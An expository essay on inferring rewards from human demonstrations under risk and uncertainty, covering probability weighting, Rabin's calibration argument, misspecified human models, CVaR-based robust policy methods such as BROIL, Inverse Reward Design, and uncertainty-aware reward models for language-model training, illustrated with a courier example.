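The inferred losses average 12,000 across all the couriers who rely on their own trips, but a learner that observes only one of them will probably infer that the courier doesn't mind crashing. If couriers who crash leave the job, the learner observes only the ones who seem not to mind.

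Even highly skilled demonstrators may misjudge rare events, because skill usually comes from practice, and a courier needs about 3,000 trips to have a 95% chance of even one crash. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of parents who read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. Their doctor knows the same figure but has probably never seen such a seizure, and may give the risk less weight than they do. An expert who knows a danger mainly from years of uneventful work is likely to resemble the students who clicked buttons, while a pilot who studies accident reports may be closer to those who read the odds. The experiments don't show how either would treat a 1 in 1,000 risk, because the rarest event in the Haifa study had a probability of 2.5%. Inferring even the direction of the error therefore requires knowing how the demonstrator learned the odds.

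### Small gambles and large losses

A learner might instead explain a courier's caution with a curved utility function, fit the curve to everyday choices and then use it to estimate how bad a crash would be for the courier. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that extrapolating from small stakes to large ones in this way can lead to absurd conclusions. His result applies to a person who maximises expected utility of wealth, with a utility function that flattens as wealth rises. If this person would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse any coin flip that could lose them $1,000, however much they could win.

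A short calculation shows why. Let D be the utility the person would lose by losing $100. Since they refuse the small coin flip, gaining $110 would add at most D. Utility flattens, so the last $100 of that gain adds at most 10/11 of D. The person would still refuse the coin flip if they were $110 richer, so the next $110 adds at most 10/11 of D, the $110 after that at most (10/11)² of D, and so on. Even an unlimited gain therefore adds at most

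$$D\left(1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots\right) = 11D.$$

In the other direction, each step hurts more than the last. The first $110 lost takes away at least 1.1D, the next at least 1.1²D, and nine steps, or $990, at least

$$D\left(1.1 + 1.1^2 + \dots + 1.1^9\right) \approx 14.9D.$$

Losing $1,000 is therefore worse than any gain is good.

Suppose the courier refuses a coin flip between losing 10 minutes and gaining 11, and the learner fits the least risk-averse exponential utility curve that explains this, U(x) = −e^(−0.0091x). According to this curve, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 12,000 minutes is as bad as losing about 11,240 minutes for certain. Reducing the risk to 1 in a billion only lowers this to about 9,700. The courier's choices about a few minutes contain no information about losses of 12,000, so these predictions come entirely from the formula the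 learner chose.

Even if the person refuses the small gamble only while their wealth is between $1,000 below and $11,000 above its present level, the same calculation implies that they would refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance of $5 million. The argument therefore doesn't require them to refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth, which some defenders of expected utility say nobody would do.

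Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes a different reply, from Cox and Sadiraj, that the problem affects utility of wealth but not utility of income. If people apply the same utility curve to each gain or loss regardless of their wealth, then refusing the gamble when richer adds no information about the curve beyond refusing it now, and the calculation can't continue after its first step. The drawback of this reply is that a person's satisfaction with a given level of wealth now depends on where they started, as in prospect theory.

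Prospect theory explains the small refusal by loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's median student wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept a coin flip that could lose $100, and $280 to accept one that could lose $150. A utility function with a kink at zero, where losses count about twice as much as gains, fits these answers reasonably well. It also explains why someone would refuse to risk $100 for $110, without implying that they would refuse to risk $1,000 for $1 million.

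Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments similar to Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility. So a learner that switches to another model of risk still has to check what that model predicts at stakes far larger than those in the demonstrations.

### How far an error in the model spreads

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model produces a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study a learner that chooses the reward parameters θ under which the recorded actions are most probable. They measure the error in the learner's model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities, π\*, and the assumed ones, π̃.

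For any problem with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves arbitrarily close to the learner's model in every state, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from unlucky data.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The person gets more reward from low numbers if θ is near 0, and from high numbers if θ is near 1. The true θ is near 0, but the person wildly overvalues a tiny interval around 1, the exact number the learner records. The interval is so narrow that the assumed model of the person is almost perfect overall, yet the learner infers from the choice of 1 that θ is near 1. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice,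 because the bias has to match the recorded data exactly.

Their positive result excludes these constructions. On average over possible data sets, the inferred parameters θ̃ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

so halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The condition is *strong log-concavity*. As the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must bend downwards at a rate of at least c, under both the real and the assumed behaviour. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises mustn't become attractive again as it rises further. This sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up is best when a reward is at most 4 or at least 6, and not in between.

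They also tested more ordinary biases. In small gridworlds where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed past lava towards a distant goal. In a game about landing a spacecraft, ten people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. In both settings, the inferred reward became more accurate as the learner's model came closer to the demonstrators' behaviour. But each test involved inferring only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the accidental moves in the gridworlds were frequent rather than rare.

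A rare crash is a harder case, even with an ordinary bias. Suppose a crash costs the courier 12,000 minutes, beta is 1 and the road saves 10 minutes. Because the courier overweights the crash, the road is worth about −91 to them, and in practice they always refuse it. The learner's model, given the correct loss, predicts refusal 88% of the time. The divergence between the courier's behavior and this prediction is only ln(1/0.88), or about 0.13. But a larger loss makes the refusals more probable under the model, so the learner's estimate rises to the maximum it allows. The likelihood is almost flat at such losses, which makes c practically zero and the bound useless. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its condition fails could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

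Skalse and Abate find that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can ruin the inference, while Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to that error. The results differ because the two analyses allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that the demonstrations identify a single θ, which rules out the huge shaping potentials behind Skalse and Abate's finding. The proportional bound therefore applies best to a learner that starts with most of the reward's structure and has only a few numbers to estimate.

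The kind of error matters as well as its size. In his thesis, Skalse derives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inference goes wrong. In the courier example, a wrong beta only rescales the inferred rewards, so the same road is still best. Overweighting multiplies the loss from a crash but not the minutes saved, so it can change which road is best.

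### Learning the bias from data

A learner could try to estimate the weighting curve together with the reward. Choices at one level of risk reveal only the product of the decision weight and the loss, but choices at a second level can help separate the two. The courier demands 101 minutes at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 21 minutes at 1 in 10,000. The ratio of these demands is nearly 5, which implies a δ of about 0.69, and the learner can then recover the true loss of 12,000.

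This works only if the formula for the curve is right. A courier who gives every small probability half the weight the formula gives, but for whom a crash is as bad as losing 24,000 minutes, makes the same choices. To tell these cases apart, the learner can offer a gamble with a known loss, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a 600-minute delay. If the courier would accept this gamble to save 5 minutes but not to save less, the weight is 5/600, or about 0.0083, and the loss from a crash is again about 12,000 minutes.

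The learner then has to assume that the courier weights crashes and delays alike, and that the weight is the same for odds the courier has been told and odds learned on the road. Wulff and colleagues found signs that people weight told and learned odds differently, at least when choosing between a risky option and a safe one. A weighting curve estimated from a questionnaire may therefore be wrong for an experienced driver.

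The evidence on learning biases from demonstrations is mixed. Hong and colleagues report that Reddy and colleagues improved the inferred reward by also learning people's false beliefs about how a system responds to their actions. Shah and colleagues tried to learn more general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, which fits Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. The supervised method of Schwarzer and colleagues would need examples with known rewards, which are easy to produce for delays but very hard for fatal crashes.

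Chan, Critch and Dragan showed that an irrational demonstrator can be more informative than an optimal one if the learner knows the type of irrationality. Suppose the mountain road saves the courier 60 minutes but carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a crash, which would delay the courier by either 5,000 or 9,000 minutes. A courier who uses the true odds takes the road in both cases, because the expected loss is only 5 or 9 minutes. A courier who overweights the risk treats it as a loss of 42 or 76 minutes, and so takes the road in the first case and refuses it in the second. A learner that knows the weighting curve can infer from this one choice which delay is right. A learner that assumes undistorted odds would infer from a refusal that the delay is at least 60,000 minutes.

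## Choosing actions when the reward is uncertain

A learner with a posterior over reward functions still has to pick one policy. Suppose the learner takes over the courier's van, and a farmer then opens a track across a meadow. Driving straight across covers 500 metres of grass and saves 25 minutes compared with the valley road. Driving round the edge covers 10 metres of grass and saves 6 minutes. The outcome of each route is certain, so the learner is unsure only how much the courier would mind damaging the meadow. It assigns probability 0.90 to no harm, 0.08 to some harm (each metre is as bad as losing 0.1 minutes) and 0.02 to great harm (each metre is as bad as losing 1 minute). The courier never had the chance to use the track, so no demonstration covers the meadow and these probabilities come from the prior.

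| Policy | No harm (0.90) | Some harm (0.08) | Great harm (0.02) | Posterior mean | CVaR, worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the meadow | 25 | −25 | −475 | 11.0 | −205 | −475 |
| Round the edge | 6 | 5 | −4 | 5.7 | 1.4 | −4 |
| Valley road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule leads to a different route. Using the posterior mean leads to driving across, although this loses nearly eight hours a trip if the last reward function is right. Using CVaR leads to the edge. The worst 5% includes all of the 0.02 probability but only 0.03 of the 0.08, so the minutes saved still carry some weight. Using the worst case leads to the valley.

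The rules also respond differently to the probabilities. If the probability of great harm were 0.05 and that of no harm were 0.87, the mean would favour the edge and CVaR would favour the valley. The worst-case rule would favour the valley even if the probability of great harm were one in a billion.

### How far a policy may fall short

A learner can also test a policy before using it. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a limit on the *policy loss*, which is the expected return a policy gives up compared with the best policy for the demonstrator's true reward. Since they don't know that reward, they use samples from the posterior:

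1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. Under each one, subtract the tested policy's expected return from that of the best policy.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Read off a loss slightly beyond the chosen quantile, to allow for luck in the sampling.

For the 95% quantile, 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the position in the sorted list is

$$\left\lceil 950 + 1.645\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.95 \times 0.05} - 0.5 \right\rceil = 961.$$

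The confidence level covers only sampling error. It gives no protection against a bad prior or a wrong model of the demonstrator.

A quantile used in this way is called *value at risk* (VaR), and it does not depend on how large the losses beyond the cut-off are. In the meadow example, driving across loses 0, 30 or 475 minutes compared with the best route, so the 95% quantile of its loss is 30 minutes. It would still be 30 even if great harm were a hundred times worse. To account for a reward function with a probability of 2%, a learner needs a higher quantile, such as 99%, or a measure such as CVaR that averages the tail.

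Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds. They scaled each reward function so that the absolute values of its weights summed to 1, because otherwise multiplying the rewards by a constant could make the loss arbitrarily large. With one demonstration, the bound on the 95% quantile averaged 0.94, and the true loss stayed within the bound about 98% of the time. An older bound that holds for every reward function gave 142.59, and lowering it to 0.94 would have taken 23,146 demonstrations.

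They also ranked three driving policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. They compared this ranking with a worst-case bound that depends only on how often each policy produces each feature.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

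The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because the car is always in some lane but seldom in a collision, so a preference for the right lane makes the largest difference to the feature counts. The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly because the posterior makes it improbable that the demonstrator cared mainly about lanes. But when demonstrators took a random action 20% of the time and the learner set beta at 50, treating them as nearly perfect, the posterior was misleading and the bound often fell below the true loss. Beta values above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds.

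### Balancing the average against the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the posterior to choose the policy as well as to test it. Their method, BROIL, maximises a weighted sum,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

where R is a reward function drawn from the posterior, ψ is the policy's performance under it, and α is the size of the tail. With λ at 1, only the average counts, and with λ at 0, only the tail. In the meadow example with a 5% tail, the learner drives across only if λ is above about 0.975. Otherwise it takes the edge.

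BROIL finds the best policy with a *linear programme*, an optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The main unknowns are u(s, a), the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The return under any reward function is then a weighted sum of these numbers. For a posterior of N sampled reward functions with probabilities pᵢ, the programme is

$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\;\; \lambda\sum_i p_i\psi_i + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

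$$\text{with}\quad z_i \ge \sigma - \psi_i,\quad z_i \ge 0,\quad u \ge 0,$$

$$\sum_a u(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\,u(s',a) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The last line requires the visits to each state to equal the probability of starting there, p₀(s), plus the discounted transitions into it. At the optimum, σ is the cut-off for the tail, and zᵢ measures how far performance under reward function i falls below that cut-off. Dividing u(s, a) by the sum of u over all actions in state s gives the probability of taking action a there. Once they had the posterior, Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

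In one test, a factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing is cheap on average but might be very expensive, especially for the oldest machines. With 2,000 sampled cost functions and a 1% tail, the policy for λ = 1 never replaces anything. The policy for λ = 0 always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. It chooses randomly in those two states because each action is expensive under some cost functions, and mixing the actions limits the loss under each function.

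BROIL's results also depend on the baseline the learner compares returns with. Adding a constant to every policy's return under one reward function does not change how the policies rank under that function, but it can change their CVaR and worst case across functions. The meadow table gives returns relative to the valley road, so the valley scores 0 in every column. If returns are measured relative to driving across instead, the edge scores −19, 30 and 471, and the valley scores −25, 25 and 475. Driving across then scores 0 in every column and ranks first by both CVaR and worst case, while the ranking by mean stays the same.

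Brown and colleagues offer two versions of ψ, the plain expected return and the expected return minus the demonstrator's. They compared them in a gridworld where a single demonstration avoided red cells but didn't show how bad they were. With λ at 0 and a 5% tail, the version that subtracts the demonstrator's return avoided red cells completely. The plain version took a shortcut through a red cell, because the white cells on the longer route might be bad too. For a learner replacing a courier who always took the valley, the demonstrator's return is a natural baseline, but using it builds in a preference for what the demonstrator did.

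In the same gridworld, BROIL beat maximum-entropy IRL and a worst-case method on both average performance and CVaR. Brown and colleagues computed these scores across the posterior instead of under a known true reward. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL optimises its objective well, but it doesn't test whether the posterior is accurate.

The linear programme needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. The learner runs its current policy, scores the same runs under every sampled reward function and finds the cut-off for the tail. It then adjusts the policy slightly to favour actions with good results, giving extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy does badly. With λ at 0.5 and a 5% tail, a reward function in the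 tail counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside it. Scoring the same runs many times takes more computation but no extra runs.

Javed and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that should pick up litter and stay out of a grey border. The learner had three pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair labelled. In 100 steps, the robot collected 8.4 pieces of litter on average and spent 0.1 steps in the border. A policy trained on the posterior mean reward collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there, and the best of the other methods, behaviour cloning, collected 3.4. Under the mean reward, being in the white area inside the border was worth about as much as collecting litter, so the robot could earn reward without collecting any. Many of the sampled reward functions gave negative reward for being in the white area, so a cautious policy had to collect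 litter to do well under those too. The reported results use the method's best setting of λ, 0.8, which may make its lead look larger than it would be in practice.

### Terrain that training never included

The meadow's reward was uncertain because the meadow never appeared in the demonstrations. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, studies the same gap in reward functions that people write by hand. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works well in a training environment of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. The function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

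Their learner treats the written reward as evidence about what she wants. If w̃ are the written weights and w\* the true ones, the model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi},$$

where φ̃ is the average feature count that a robot following w̃ would produce in the training environment. The lava count there is zero for every reward she could have written. The true weight on lava is therefore always multiplied by zero, and its posterior is the same as its prior. The learner samples weights from the posterior and looks for a path that does well under the worst of them. Since some samples make lava terrible, it goes around. The method is closely related to IRL, because one of its approximations treats the behaviour that w̃ produces in training as a set of demonstrations.

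Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained on maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, then tested on maps with 5% lava and counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each terrain. In a harder test, it had only 50 raw sensor readings and no feature for lava, but it still did much better than a robot that followed the written reward. All the methods did worse when the robot first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target before reasoning about rewards. The planner also needed a reference point for returns. The average feature counts from training worked best in preliminary tests, although the researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

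They admit that a planner of this kind avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would go around a pot of gold. It may also have trouble finding a route. If each of the 20 streets on a route has a 5% chance of containing something unfamiliar, 64% of routes contain at least one unfamiliar thing. Brown and colleagues argue that the amount of caution should depend on the stakes. A car should treat an unknown object in its lane as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner can be less cautious about a new floor pattern because a mistake would do much less harm.

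Ellis and colleagues apply the idea to demonstrations. They drove a simulated robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud, and computed a posterior over 64 reward functions, with weights from −2 to 1 for grass, mud and asphalt. If the posterior for a terrain's weight is close to flat, their rule uses the lowest possible weight. Otherwise, it uses the posterior mean. They tested the learned rewards on three routes with mud.

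| Route | Time in mud, uniform prior | Time in mud, informed prior | Time in mud, maximum entropy | Path length, uniform prior | Path length, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 6% | 31% | 336 | 327 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 436 | 267 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 455 | 465 |

Avoiding mud made the second route 63% longer and added little to the others. However, the published figures imply that the rule for uncertain terrain never took effect. The rule applied only to terrain with a flatness score of at least 0.99, and mud scored 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one. The robot therefore used the posterior means for mud, −0.69 and −1.25, which were far below the weight of 1 for asphalt. Maximum-entropy IRL had left mud's weight at its starting value of 0, above the weight for grass. The experiment supports averaging over the posterior instead of keeping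 an arbitrary starting value, but it doesn't test the rule's extra caution.

### Counting the same risk twice

These methods make the learner cautious because the courier's reward function is uncertain, whereas the courier may be cautious because a trip can turn out badly by chance. BROIL handles only the learner's caution, since it averages over chance outcomes under each reward function before applying CVaR. If the penalty for a crash is known to be 12,000 minutes, BROIL gives the mountain road in case B a value of −2 for any λ, just as in case A. Brown and colleagues note that other methods assume the demonstrator is risk-averse and try to match that attitude.

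A designer who wants both kinds of caution can easily count one risk twice. At a crash risk of 1 in 1,000, a courier who plans for the worst 5% of trips and would lose 12,000 minutes in a crash acts like a risk-neutral courier who would lose 20 times as much. Both take the mountain road only if it saves at least 240 minutes. A learner that assumes the first courier is risk-neutral will therefore infer a loss 20 times too large. If its designer then adds a safety margin by making it plan for the worst 5% of trips, the learner multiplies the loss by 20 again.

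| Learner's explanation of the courier | How the learner plans | Minutes the road must save |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the worst 5%, crash costs 12,000 | By the average | 12 |
| Looks at the worst 5%, crash costs 12,000 | By the worst 5% | 240 |
| Risk-neutral, crash costs 240,000 | By the average | 240 |
| Risk-neutral, crash costs 240,000 | By the worst 5% | 4,800 |

The last learner would refuse a road even if it saved more than three days a trip, although the courier would take the same road to save four hours. The inferred loss already includes the courier's caution, and the planner applies that caution again.

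Keeping both explanations in the posterior avoids the mistake only if each loss stays paired with its attitude to risk. A learner that combines the larger loss from one with the stronger caution from the other gets a threshold of 4,800, which neither explanation supports. The learner can still allow for what it doesn't know. If it knows that the courier considers the worst 5% of outcomes but not whether the courier loses 12,000 or 24,000 minutes in a crash, the possible thresholds are 240 and 480. Choosing 480 to be safe adds the learner's own caution without counting the courier's twice.

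### Uncertain rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train on human feedback. They usually start from comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers, whereas most of the methods above infer rewards from demonstrations. The developers then fit a *reward model* that scores the preferred answers higher, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

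A reward model's scores can be unreliable. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and they gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Training a language model on such scores normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Banerjee and colleagues multiply this penalty by the variance of the score, so the language model changes less where the score is uncertain.

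They trained 80 language models with this method and 80 with the ordinary one for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. The new method reduced the variance of the results by a factor of 2.5 to 9, while the average reward was statistically the same. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model may explain part of this reduction. In six of the combinations, another language model scored each answer with a range on a 100-point scale. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which would make the penalty 33 times as strong as usual. The largest language model they trained had only 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading systems.

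*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns a distribution of rewards instead of a single score. Despite the title, the method also relies on comparisons, here between recorded courses of action. Some recordings appear in far fewer comparisons than others. A recording that wins 9 of 10 comparisons and one that wins 90 of 100 have the same success rate, but the first rate is about three times as uncertain. The reward model represents this difference in uncertainty, and the researchers then use CVaR to choose a policy. They report better worst-case results than earlier methods in mazes and robot control, and apply the method to language models.

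Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so these methods also need a reference point. Xu and colleagues set the average recording's reward to zero. A recording's reward then measures how likely it is to beat the average one.

### When to ask instead of hedging

If the learner could find out how the courier feels about the meadow before choosing a route, it would save an average of 0.90 × 25 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 0 = 22.9 minutes a trip. This is 11.9 minutes more than it would save by driving across without asking, 17.2 more than by taking the edge, and 22.9 more than by keeping to the valley. A learner that hedges more therefore has more to gain from asking.

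The learner can find out nearly all it needs by asking whether the courier would cross the meadow to save 25 minutes. The courier would say yes only if the meadow doesn't matter. If the courier says no, the edge is the best route on average, worth 3.2 minutes. Taking both possible answers into account, the expected saving is 22.8 minutes. The learner doesn't need to know how bad great harm would be. If answering takes the courier a minute, the question is worth asking even for a single trip, and the learner can reuse the answer on every later trip.

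Hedging is better than asking when there is no time to ask, as with an object in a car's lane, or when the courier doesn't know the answer either. When the stakes are small, as with the vacuum cleaner's new floor pattern, interrupting someone to ask may do more harm than a mistake would.

A learner can also ask for more demonstrations. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) describes a hypothetical hospital robot that has to lift a patient with a back injury. The robot watches an experienced person, calculates a bound on its policy loss and tries to improve its policy. If the bound is still too high, it requests another demonstration and repeats the process.

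This works only if the new demonstrations bear on what is uncertain. A hundred more trips through the valley, recorded before the meadow opened, would not change the probabilities in the meadow table. Nobody can safely demonstrate a rare disaster, so the learner has to describe the risk and ask how much the person would give up to avoid it. The answer may overstate the loss, because people tend to overweight small probabilities that they read about.
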